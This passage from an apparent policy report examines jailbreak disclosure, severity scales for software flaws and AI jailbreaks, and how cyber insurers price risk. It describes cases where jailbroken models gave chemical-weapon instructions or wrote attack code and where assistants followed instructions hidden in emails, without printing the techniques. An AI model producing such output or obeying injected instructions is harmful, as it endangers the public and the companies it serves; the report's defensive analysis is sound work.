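Some developers restrict researchers much further. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help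 with cyberattacks is more open. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check who was submitting a report, grade the jailbreak, and alert all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. It would keep the details secret for a limited period while developers worked on a fix. It would also publish aggregate figures on the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long fixes took.

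The same approach would suit entries like the invented one: the rate and test conditions would be public, and the working attacks would be in a restricted annex. FLARE-AI's design similarly sends public information to incident databases and full technical details to developers. If the secrecy period ended without a fix, the registry would publish the rate and keep the annex closed.

Publishing the rate would still help attackers choose the most vulnerable model. But attackers can easily compare models themselves, whereas few customers or insurers can run hundreds of careful trials. For a weakness that might expose a company's inbox, the public benefit probably outweighs the help to attackers. For jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, even naming the weakest model might be dangerous. The registry could report these jailbreaks only as totals across all models until the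 developer had brought the rate down.

Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but a clearinghouse would have to store at least some that way. It could limit the damage from a theft by holding only the public part and leaving each annex with the laboratory that ran the test.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think fear of lawsuits may also lead developers to ignore reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A registry that relied on developers to file entries would probably have the largest gaps for companies least willing to look for problems. Outside testers could fill some of those gaps, but probing a model for harmful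 answers usually breaks its developer's terms of use, so the registry would need developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith.

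## Whether severity scores measure risk

A registry entry also has to show how serious a weakness is. Security specialists have scored software flaws for two decades, and AI companies are now drafting severity scales for jailbreaks. An insurer needs to know how often a weakness will cost its customers money, and how much. Severity scores were not designed to predict this, and users who treat them as measures of risk often set the wrong priorities.

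### What CVSS, EPSS and KEV measure

A rater produces a CVSS 3.1 base score by choosing a value for each of eight properties. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user must take part. Three describe the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

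Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet read all of a server's data, but not change it. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formula, which adds a term for exploitability to a term for impact:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The four multipliers after 8.22 represent an attack that works over the network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges and no user involvement. The 0.56 represents a total loss of confidentiality. The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5, which counts as high severity. If the victim has to click a link, the last multiplier falls to 0.62 and the score to 6.5, which counts as medium.

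This calculation does not include how many attackers are interested in the flaw, how many companies run the software or what their data is worth. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using the base score alone to assess risk. Users can also rate current threats and the importance of the affected system, but these ratings are optional.

EPSS estimates the probability of attack, one of the missing quantities. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) describe the original version in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*. They studied 25,159 vulnerabilities and found evidence that attackers had exploited 921 of them, or 3.7%, within a year of publication. Their statistical model used 16 features, including the supplier and whether working attack code was public. Current versions predict exploitation over the next 30 days and update every day.

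An insurer that sells one-year policies could convert the 30-day forecast to a one-year forecast. If a flaw has a 2% chance of exploitation in 30 days, and that chance stays constant, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.98^(365/30), or about 22%. Hellsten and colleagues use this conversion but call the assumption of a constant chance naive, since the probability can change daily. The result is also the chance that somebody exploits the flaw anywhere, which is much higher than the chance that somebody exploits it against a particular customer.

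KEV records exploitation that has already happened. This evidence is more certain than a forecast, but it comes later and does not include the number of victims or their losses. Hellsten and colleagues also note that a dangerous flaw can be left out of the catalogue because it has no patch. A similar catalogue for AI would have to drop the patch requirement to include weaknesses nobody can fix.

A flaw with a higher severity score can pose less risk. In an invented example, a flaw that scores 9.8 has a 0.1% chance each year of costing a given customer $200,000, so its expected cost is $200 a year. Another flaw scores 6.5 but has a 5% chance each year of causing the same loss, so its expected cost is $10,000 a year. A company that fixed the higher-scoring flaw first would leave the riskier one until later.

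### Disagreement between raters

A severity score is most useful if different people give the same flaw the same score. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) by asking 196 CVSS users to rate four real weaknesses each. For a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, about 70% classified the attack as network and 30% as local. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for every flaw the researchers examined, and one participant compared people's opinions to coin tosses.

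Raters also disagree about what counts as user interaction, which matters for scoring attacks on AI assistants. In a stored cross-site scripting attack, the attacker plants code in a web page, and it runs when somebody visits. The official guidance counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. In the Copilot attacks, the employee never opens the malicious email but later asks the assistant a question. Raters would probably disagree about whether asking it counts as user interaction, and counting it lowers the score in the earlier calculation from 7.5 to 6.5.

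Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same weaknesses again, and 68% changed at least one severity rating. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it.

The study probably overstates how much raters disagree in general, because the researchers chose properties that experts had already found difficult. Version 4.0 of CVSS has since replaced scope with separate ratings for damage to other systems. Most participants still considered CVSS useful, which is reasonable if they only need to decide roughly what to fix first. Disagreement between raters would be a bigger problem for an insurer that tied premiums to severity bands, because two customers with the same flaw could pay different prices depending on who rated it.

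### Disagreement between scoring systems

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, a research model called the Exploitability Index, and SSVC, a decision tree that recommends how urgently to act. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

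Some disagreement is expected, because a flaw can be severe but unattractive to attackers. But the result shows that a customer's list of urgent repairs depends heavily on which system the customer uses. CVSS also gave so many flaws the same score that its top 20, including ties, contained 198 flaws.

The researchers then examined all 1,226 vulnerabilities in KEV at the time and looked up their monthly EPSS scores before they entered the catalogue:

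| Highest EPSS score before entering KEV | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 244 | 19.9% |
| Below 50% | 707 | 57.7% |
| No score at all | 275 | 22.4% |

Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS is not a reliable predictor on its own. But 50% is a demanding threshold for such rare events. If EPSS gave each of 1,000 flaws a 5% chance of exploitation and attackers exploited 50 of them, the forecast would be accurate even though none of the 50 had a high score. An insurer with many customers cares more about whether the predicted rate of exploitation matches the actual rate than about identifying each exploited flaw in advance.

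The missing scores are a more serious problem, because no pricing method can use a forecast that does not exist. EPSS scores only flaws that have a CVE number, and attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before it gets one. Novel attacks on AI models would create the same gap.

### A test at a fixed budget

Security teams have time to examine only some of the flaws published each month, so the ranking of flaws matters more to them than the exact scores. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (November 2026) imagined a team that could examine 5% of new vulnerabilities. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after it appeared in the NVD, removed flaws already in KEV, and ranked the rest by CVSS and by EPSS. They then checked which ones entered KEV over the next 180 days.

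| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible vulnerabilities | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Number the team could examine | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later KEV entries | 40 | 11 |
| Found by ranking on EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Found by ranking on CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Possible CVSS results, depending on how ties are broken | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Missed by both rankings | 21 | 6 |

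EPSS clearly did better in 2025. In early 2026, CVSS found one more than EPSS, but a different rule for ties could have reversed the order. A random 5% sample would have found two of the 40 in 2025 on average, so CVSS was probably somewhat better than chance. But severity alone did not determine most of the CVSS selection. In 2025, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws that all scored 9.8, and the researchers chose among those flaws by publication date.

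The CVSS ranking also depends heavily on scores from suppliers and other outside bodies, now that NIST no longer routinely adds its own. When the researchers removed those outside scores, the number found by CVSS fell from five to one in 2025 and from four to none in 2026. Removing them left many flaws with no score, so the drop does not show that outside raters are better.

KEV is an incomplete measure of exploitation. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of around 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month, about ten times the number in the whole KEV catalogue when Koscinski and colleagues studied it. A ranking that misses a future KEV entry might still identify other flaws that attackers are using. A newer version of EPSS came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes it as a 23% improvement, although Empirical's team helped create EPSS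 and has an interest in its success.

The US government has stopped relying on severity to decide which flaws to fix first. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued a directive that tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer others. It replaces two earlier directives (CISA, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies no longer have to use CVSS to make these decisions. They consider whether the public can reach the system, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. Whether the public can reach a system depends on the agency's own network, so a central registry could not supply that information.

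### The Fable 5 dispute

Two days after CISA's directive, the US government had to respond to a jailbreak, though there was no accepted scale for rating jailbreaks' severity. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted organisations.

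Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon's warning set off a scramble inside the White House. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

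Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the attack demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. It had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it published no success rates for the weaker models, so readers can't tell how reliably those models could do the work. But other researchers could repeat the comparison because the weaker models were already available.

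The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

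Much of the dispute is about what to compare the jailbreak with. It looks serious compared with a model that refuses to help with attacks at all, but minor compared with tools that anyone could already use. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known which comparison to make and what evidence to produce. The scale might not have prevented the order, since a government can restrict a model for reasons that no technical score covers.

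The episode also shows that a jailbreak's severity score may be a poor predictor of the losses that follow. Customers lost access for 18 days because of the government's response, whether or not anyone had used the jailbreak to cause harm. Fable had been public for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. A similar order against an established model could interrupt thousands of businesses at once.

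### Anthropic's proposed scale

Anthropic responded by drafting a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. In a second post, Anthropic describes five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). CJS-0 is for findings that are only informational, and the levels from CJS-1 to CJS-4 are low, medium, high and critical. Four criteria determine the level:

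| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one narrow target | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works on the first or second try |
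| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

A rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops and assigns CJS-0. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have been rated CJS-0. The rater can raise the provisional level but not lower it, for reasons such as one exceptionally dangerous output or a weakness that will take a long time to fix. The second reason matters for residual risk because it allows a lasting weakness to be rated as more severe than one the developer can fix quickly.

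Measuring capability gain against existing tools makes sense for a government deciding whether to restrict one model. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw of 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have scored highly in December 2021, but the same model would score zero today because every scanner can detect it.

The same rule can mislead an insurer. If every widely used model can help with a certain attack, jailbreaking any one of them gives an attacker no added capability, even as the number of attacks rises. A low score would then mean only that a single model makes little difference, and losses could still be high. An insurer would also need to know when each score was assigned, because a six-month-old score may reflect outdated tools.

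The severity levels are also hard to convert into money. Anthropic intends each level to be "several times" more serious than the one below but doesn't specify the multiple. A critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one if the multiple is three, and 1,000 times as serious if it is ten. Loss data could show which multiple is closer, but the draft does not depend on such data.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a framework owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and favors having an industry body run it. This concern is strongest for capability gain, because a developer can choose the tasks and the weaker models used in the comparison. An outside laboratory could reduce the problem by running the same comparison with tasks the developer has not seen.

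### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a formula that puts more emphasis on how many models a technique affects. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives it as:

Score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

Each variable runs from 0 to 1:

- BV, the vendor blast radius, is the share of the tested AI companies whose models the jailbreak affects.
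- BM, the model blast radius, is the share of tested models it affects.
- RT, retargetability, is the share of tested forbidden subjects on which it works.
- FD, fidelity, is the average quality of the forbidden answers, measured by their detail, correctness and plausibility.

Suppose a jailbreak works on three of five companies' models (0.6), five of ten models (0.5) and seven of ten subjects (0.7), with an average answer quality of 80% (0.8). Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.075 + 0.21 + 0.24), or 6.75.

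Now compare it with a second jailbreak that works on only one of the ten models but produces perfect answers on every subject. Its values are 0.2, 0.1, 1 and 1. The ranking depends on the weights:

| Weights for BV, BM, RT and FD | First jailbreak | Second jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0DIN's: 0.25, 0.15, 0.3, 0.3 | 6.75 | 6.65 |
| Equal: 0.25 each | 6.5 | 5.75 |
| More weight on the answers: 0.2, 0.1, 0.35, 0.35 | 6.95 | 7.5 |

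No set of weights is right for everyone. A company that uses only the model affected by the second jailbreak should worry about that jailbreak, whatever its overall score. An insurer whose customers use many different models has more reason to worry about the first, because those customers could all file claims at once.

Because the score adds its variables together, a technique that worked on every model and subject but gave worthless answers would score 7 out of 10. 0DIN's minimum quality standards should keep most such cases out of the programme, but they do not change the formula. Retargetability also counts all subjects equally. 0DIN's five standard tests include instructions for making a nerve agent and passages copied from a Harry Potter novel, and success on either adds the same amount. This is a sensible way to measure how flexible a technique is, but the nerve agent instructions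 could do far more harm.

0DIN's scale and Anthropic's can also rate the same technique differently. 0DIN gives a higher score to a technique that works on many companies' models. Anthropic's scale would give that technique a low score for capability gain if those models could already do the same work without a jailbreak. A registry that published both scores would need to explain the difference, or customers might assume that one was a mistake.

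### Scoring the whole system

The security organisation OWASP is developing a broader scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). According to Resilient Cyber, written by a founding member of the project, AIVSS has reached version 0.8 and covers problems such as data poisoning and misaligned agents as well as model manipulation. It focuses first on the main security risks of AI agents. Other founding members come from US government agencies, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, so no single developer controls it.

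A score for agents could come closer to measuring risk, because an agent's access and permissions affect the damage it can do. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that can change a company's servers. But whoever publishes a general score does not know how each company has connected its agent. CVSS leaves users to adjust the score for their own systems, and in the survey by Wunder and colleagues only 55% used the optional scores at work. If AIVSS relied on users in the same way, many would probably use only the general score.

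### From a score to an expected loss

Even an accurate severity score would leave an insurer without most of what it needs. In this invented example, two firms use the same assistant with the same weakness:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Malicious emails that reach the assistant each year | 20 | 200 |
| Success rate per email | 5% | 5% |
| Expected successful attacks | 1 | 10 |
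| Average loss per success | $4,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $4,000 | $600,000 |

Firm B's expected loss is 150 times Firm A's, although the registry would show the same entry for both. The difference comes from how often attackers try and what the assistant can access.

Exposure is the easiest to find out, because an insurer can ask how the customer has configured the assistant. The answers change whenever the customer connects something new, so the insurer would have to ask more than once a year or check automatically.

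The frequency of attempts is harder to measure. EPSS depends on security companies that detect attacks on many networks and share what they see. For a hosted AI model, most of the evidence is in prompts sent to the developer's servers, and customers expect those to stay private. Developers could publish monthly counts of each type of attack their filters detect without revealing anyone's prompts. The counts would omit attacks that the filters missed, but they would show whether attempts were rising.

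Only claims and incident records can show how much money was lost, and they need to include small losses as well as the cases that reach the news. An insurer with all three kinds of data would still have to work out how to turn them into a premium.

A registry could make its scores more useful for estimating risk by publishing the individual ratings behind them. CVSS already does this, so a user can see whether a 6.5 reflects limited damage or an attack that requires the victim to click something. For jailbreaks, an insurer could use 0DIN's list of affected companies, which can't be recovered from the total score, to estimate how many of its customers might claim at the same time.

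## Whether cyber insurance priced risk and improved security

Insurers have sold cyber policies since the late 1990s, which provides a long record of how they price weaknesses that customers can reduce but never eliminate. They raised prices quickly when losses rose across the market, but they have been much less successful at charging careful customers less than careless ones. It is still unclear how much they have improved security.

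### How insurers set a price

In the regulated part of the US market, insurers have to file their policies and pricing formulas with the states. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. The filings contained 69 distinct pricing formulas. Nineteen set a flat rate, with little or no adjustment for the customer. The other 50 started from a base rate and adjusted it for factors such as industry and past claims, and 39 of those also used answers to security questions.

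In slides on the same research, Romanosky and colleagues give an example of a flat rate for small businesses. The insurer assumes a 0.20% chance each year of a computer attack that costs $49,800, so the expected loss is $99.60. It keeps 35% of the premium as a margin, which brings the price to $153.

The base-rate method takes more steps. The table applies example factors from the slides to a healthcare company with $200 million in assets. The factors may come from more than one insurer, but they show how the method works.

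| Step | Factor | Premium after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the company's size | | $7,000 |
| Limit of $10 million instead of $1 million | × 4.786 | $33,502 |
| Healthcare industry | × 1.20 | $40,202 |
| If it has a security policy and reviews it every year | × 0.80 to 0.90 | $32,162 to $36,182 |
| If it has no security policy | × 1.10 to 1.20 | $44,223 to $48,243 |

The underwriter chooses a figure within each range, so two companies that give the same answers can pay prices about $4,000 apart. Good answers could save this company up to $16,000. But the questions cover only whether a document exists and whether somebody reviews it, so a company could earn the discount with a policy that its staff ignore.

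The numbers behind the formulas were also often weak. One insurer told regulators it had received no claims in three years. Another borrowed its loss trend from fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage other people's money, such as pensions. Several relied on competitors' prices, a practice that insurance professionals told the researchers was common and appropriate. Copying a competitor's prices is reasonable if the competitor has good data, but few of these insurers seem to have had such data.

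The application forms covered 118 topics, but only one form had a question about how much the company spent on security. Most forms focused on the amount and type of data the company held. That information helps an insurer estimate how expensive a breach would be, but helps little in estimating how likely one is.

### Checking the answers from outside

Insurers have since become more demanding. HeroDevs' *Cyber Insurance and End-of-Life Software* (2026) reports that applications typically had 20 to 30 yes-or-no questions before 2022, and now have 40 to 60 questions and ask for evidence. HeroDevs sells support for outdated software, so it benefits when companies worry about these checks, but other sources describe the same trend.

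Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, describe how insurers scan a company's internet-facing systems for unpatched software, open ports and missing protections. Some insurers keep scanning after selling the policy. They also warn customers about new flaws, as several did in March 2024 over one in Citrix software. CVE numbers make these warnings easier to act on, and Chubb's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* page lists its alerts by CVE number.

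A scan can expose a false answer on a form, but it misses much of a company's internal setup, including its backups and cloud configuration. For an AI assistant, it would probably miss the most important facts, such as which files the assistant can read.

Better information also has to affect the price. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, whose study Pain and Romanosky summarise, examined policies sold through one of the largest American brokers between 2019 and 2022. Outside security scores had no meaningful effect on premiums and did not predict which companies obtained cover, although other research has found them useful for predicting incidents. The companies' own questionnaire answers did predict who obtained cover. Insurers controlled their exposure mainly by limiting how much cover they sold, especially to large firms.

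This is fairly strong support for Schwarcz and Wolff's claim that premiums mostly ignore differences in security. The study covers years when cover was scarce and insurers could demand almost anything. If they did not price by security score then, they probably did not start when competition increased. But many smaller insurers had no access to the scores at the time, and wider access may have changed their practice since.

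### The ransomware years

From 2019, criminals increasingly encrypted companies' data and demanded payment to restore it. HeroDevs, citing the rating agency Fitch, reports that the average payment on a closed claim under a standalone cyber policy rose from $145,000 in 2019 to $358,000 in 2020. Insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, rose with it.

The table shows the American market. Premiums and policy counts up to 2024 come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The loss ratios up to 2023 come from the American Academy of Actuaries (2025), and the 2024 ratio comes from Tashima, who chairs its cyber committee. The 2025 figures come from the rating agency AM Best.

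| Year | Premiums | Policies | Premium per policy | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | 3.31 million | $680 | 45% |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $685 | 67% |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,288 | 67% |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,856 | 45% |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,659 | 42% |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,621 | 49% |
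| 2025 | $7.5 billion | | | 53% |

The averages are low because many of these policies are small additions to other business insurance. Even so, the average premium almost tripled in two years. Insurers also made customers pay more of each loss, rewrote their ransomware terms and began to require particular safeguards. The best known is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Allianz refused to cover an airport that had weak backups and lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access.

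Some insurers enforced these requirements after an attack. In 2022 Travelers persuaded a court to cancel a customer's policy from its first day because the customer had wrongly certified that it used multi-factor authentication. The city of Hamilton, Ontario, had not fully installed multi-factor authentication when ransomware struck in February 2024. Its insurer refused to pay, and the recovery cost the city $18.3 million. Such cases give other customers a strong reason to check the answers they give insurers, but they come too late to protect the customer that was attacked.

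Higher premiums are enough to explain the sharp fall in the loss ratio in 2022, even if the new safeguards had no effect. Premiums rose by half, while claims barely changed. Multiplying premiums by the loss ratio gives claims of about $3.2 billion in 2021 and $3.3 billion in 2022. These figures are rough because insurers measure losses against the premiums they have earned so far, not all those they have written. Claims might have kept rising without the safeguards, but an insurer's return to profit is still poor evidence that its customers became safer.

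Profits attracted competitors, and prices began to fall. Tashima dates the start of the decline to late 2022, while in the broker Marsh's global index it began in the third quarter of 2023. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026) reports that cyber prices fell 7% worldwide and 3% in the United States in the last quarter of 2025. In July 2026 S&P Global reported average price cuts of 7% in Britain, and 19% for companies with revenues between £1 billion and £5 billion.

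Losses are now rising again. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports AM Best's finding that the 2025 loss ratio was the first above 50% since the ransomware surge. Reported premiums rose slightly, but only because the insurer Beazley moved some business into the United States from abroad. Claims by outsiders against insured companies are up about 30%. These take longer to settle, so the final cost of recent policies may be higher than it now appears. At Chubb, the average claim from large businesses nearly doubled, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026).

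Cheaper cover will show whether insurers keep their safety requirements when customers can easily switch. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* finds that insurers have generally kept them so far, but that competition is leading some to offer broader cover. HeroDevs thinks insurers have cut prices while tightening the terms for outdated software. Both may be true, since an insurer can relax one condition and tighten another in the same policy.

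Claims counts are unlikely to settle these questions easily for an AI insurer. The NAIC counted nearly 50,000 reported cyber claims in 2024, almost 40% more than the year before, although regulators also changed the reporting form that year. Insurers closed 28,555 claims without payment and 9,941 with payment. The broker Willis found that 92% of the potential losses its customers reported fell within their cover. Both findings can be true because a covered loss may be smaller than the deductible, and companies often notify insurers of incidents that turn out to cost little. A database that counted every notification as a loss would greatly overstate how often insurers pay.

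### Safer customers or a safer selection

An insurer can reduce its claims by choosing safer customers or by making its customers safer, but only the second prevents harm. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms. Half have a 1% chance of a breach each year, and the other half have a 3% chance because they lack a basic safeguard, so about 20 breaches are expected a year. If the insurer drops the
riskier firms, the expected breach rate among its customers falls from 2% to 1%, but the 1,000 firms can still expect 20 breaches. If it instead persuades the riskier firms to adopt the safeguard and their risk falls to 1%, the expected total drops to 10.

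The insurer's own claims would show a breach rate of 1% in both cases, and most published evidence cannot distinguish them. Pain and Romanosky cite a Marsh study which found that customers that regularly tested their plans for responding to an attack were significantly less likely to make a breach claim. The tests may well help, but a company that runs them probably takes other precautions too. The insurer Coalition found that customers with outdated software were three times as likely to suffer an incident. This is useful for choosing customers, but it does not show how much requiring them to upgrade would reduce risk.

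Coalition also reported that 614 businesses ignored critical weaknesses it had found before selling them cover, then suffered ransomware attacks in 2024 that cost $307 million. Nobody can calculate how much its warnings were worth without knowing how many other businesses ignored similar ones and escaped attack.

Surveys suggest that insurance changes what companies buy. A survey by the security company Sophos found that 76% of companies had invested in their defences to apply for cover. Another, by Delinea, found that about 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Sophos and Delinea both sell such products, and neither survey measured whether breaches became less common. The answers are still somewhat credible, because applicants that would otherwise be refused have a reason to spend the money.

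Ning's study comes closest to a causal test. Riskier firms were more likely to buy insurance, which is consistent with adverse selection. But firms did not become riskier after they bought it, whether he measured risk by outside security scores or by incidents. This is evidence against moral hazard, but it does not show that cover made firms safer, as Trout's net regulatory effect would require.

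Insurers could run a better test with their own records. When an insurer introduces a new requirement at renewal, customers whose policies expire in January must meet it six months before those whose policies expire in July. If the January group suffered fewer attacks during those six months, and the two groups had been similar before, the requirement would be the likely cause. AI insurers could plan such a comparison from the start, for example when they first require human approval for an agent's payments.

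For now, there is probably stronger evidence that insurance helps firms after an attack than that it helps prevent one. Payouts cover close to 70% of the cost of an incident for small and medium-sized firms. About half of claims spending goes to professional help, such as lawyers and forensic investigators, whom small firms rarely employ themselves. But nearly a third of respondents to a survey by the insurer QBE did not know that their policy included free help with prevention.

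### When an old CVE reduces the payout

Some cyber policies tie the insurer's payout to the registry. Under the neglected software clause described in Chubb's *Widespread Events* (2021), a customer has 45 days to patch a flaw with a CVE entry in the National Vulnerability Database. If an attacker uses the flaw after that, the customer bears a share of the loss, and that share rises at about 90, 180 and 365 days.

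Power Up Boston's *Neglected Software Vulnerabilities and Their Costs* (2023) gives example terms for the first two periods. The limit might start at $1 million and fall to $500,000 after 45 days, when the customer also begins to pay 5% of the loss. The table applies those terms to a $400,000 loss. The terms for the three later periods are invented. The table leaves out the deductible and subtracts the customer's percentage before applying the limit.

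| Age of the unpatched flaw | Limit | Customer's percentage | Insurer pays | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 45 days | $1,000,000 | 0% | $400,000 | $0 |
| 46 to 90 days | $500,000 | 5% | $380,000 | $20,000 |
| 91 to 180 days | $250,000 | 10% | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| 181 to 365 days | $100,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Over 365 days | $50,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $350,000 |

A company that took 174 days to repair a KEV-listed flaw, the median Bitsight reports, would be in the third period and pay $150,000 of the loss itself.

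The clause works only because CVE gives both sides the same identifier and a public date. Apache published the main Log4j record on 10 December 2021, so a 45-day period would have ended on 24 January 2022. It published another record for the incomplete fix on 14 December, which would have started a separate 45-day period. A customer that installed only the first update would have met the first deadline but missed the second.

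Many attacks come too soon for the clause to affect cover. Chubb's *Stay Ahead* (2024) cites a CISA estimate that attackers exploit half of the flaws in the agency's catalogue within two days of identification, and three-quarters in less than a month. Chubb's customers have full cover during that time, which is fair to a company that needs to test an update before installing it. The clause mainly encourages companies to deal with old flaws, and the insurer keeps most of the risk from fast attacks.

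Other insurers have used a blunter rule. Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025) describes policies that deny a claim if the customer left a flaw with a severity score of 8 or more unpatched for more than 30 days. Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, objects that attackers exploit only 1% to 2% of flaws. The rule also depends on a score that raters often disagree about and that the software's own supplier now often assigns. A deadline limited to flaws known to be under attack would be easier to justify.

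These clauses remain unusual. Coalition's *Taking Responsibility in the Age of Non-Stop CVEs* reports that brokers have resisted them, although several new ones have appeared, mainly outside the United States. Coalition competes partly by not using them, but its objection becomes stronger as the number of CVE entries doubles, because every new entry creates another patching deadline for some policyholder.

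According to HeroDevs, Chubb's deadline applies only where a fix is available. If a model weakness has no patch, such as a tendency to follow hidden instructions that nobody can stop, the deadline never takes effect and the insurer carries the full risk indefinitely. The deadline is also irrelevant to hosted products such as Copilot, which the supplier patches itself.

Removing the condition about an available fix would make matters worse. A customer attacked 400 days after the weakness entered a registry would receive only $50,000 of its $400,000 loss, however carefully it had used the model. It would have no reason to take more care, because its cover would shrink over time whatever it did. Chubb's clause already has a similar problem with software that the supplier no longer supports. HeroDevs thinks such software would probably fall into the period with the least cover from the first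 day, because there is no patch date to count from. A customer can replace that software, but switching models may not help, because every competing model may share the same weakness.

An insurer could instead set a deadline for a precaution that the customer controls. If a registry entry recommended human approval for messages an assistant sends outside the company, the policy could give the customer 45 days to turn on that approval step. A customer that did so on day 20 would keep full cover, even though the model remained as easy to manipulate as before. The registry would have to list precautions that work, and somebody would have to test them.

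### NotPetya and the meaning of war

A clear price is of little use if the insurer and the policyholder disagree about what the policy covers. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released destructive software called NotPetya through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to the US government. The drug company Merck lost the use of tens of thousands of computers and claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

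Merck claimed under property policies that covered every risk they did not exclude. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. In December 2021 a New Jersey judge ruled that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. He noted that insurers had kept the same wording for years while cyberattacks by governments became common. An appeals court agreed in May 2023. The insurers still contesting the case settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear it.

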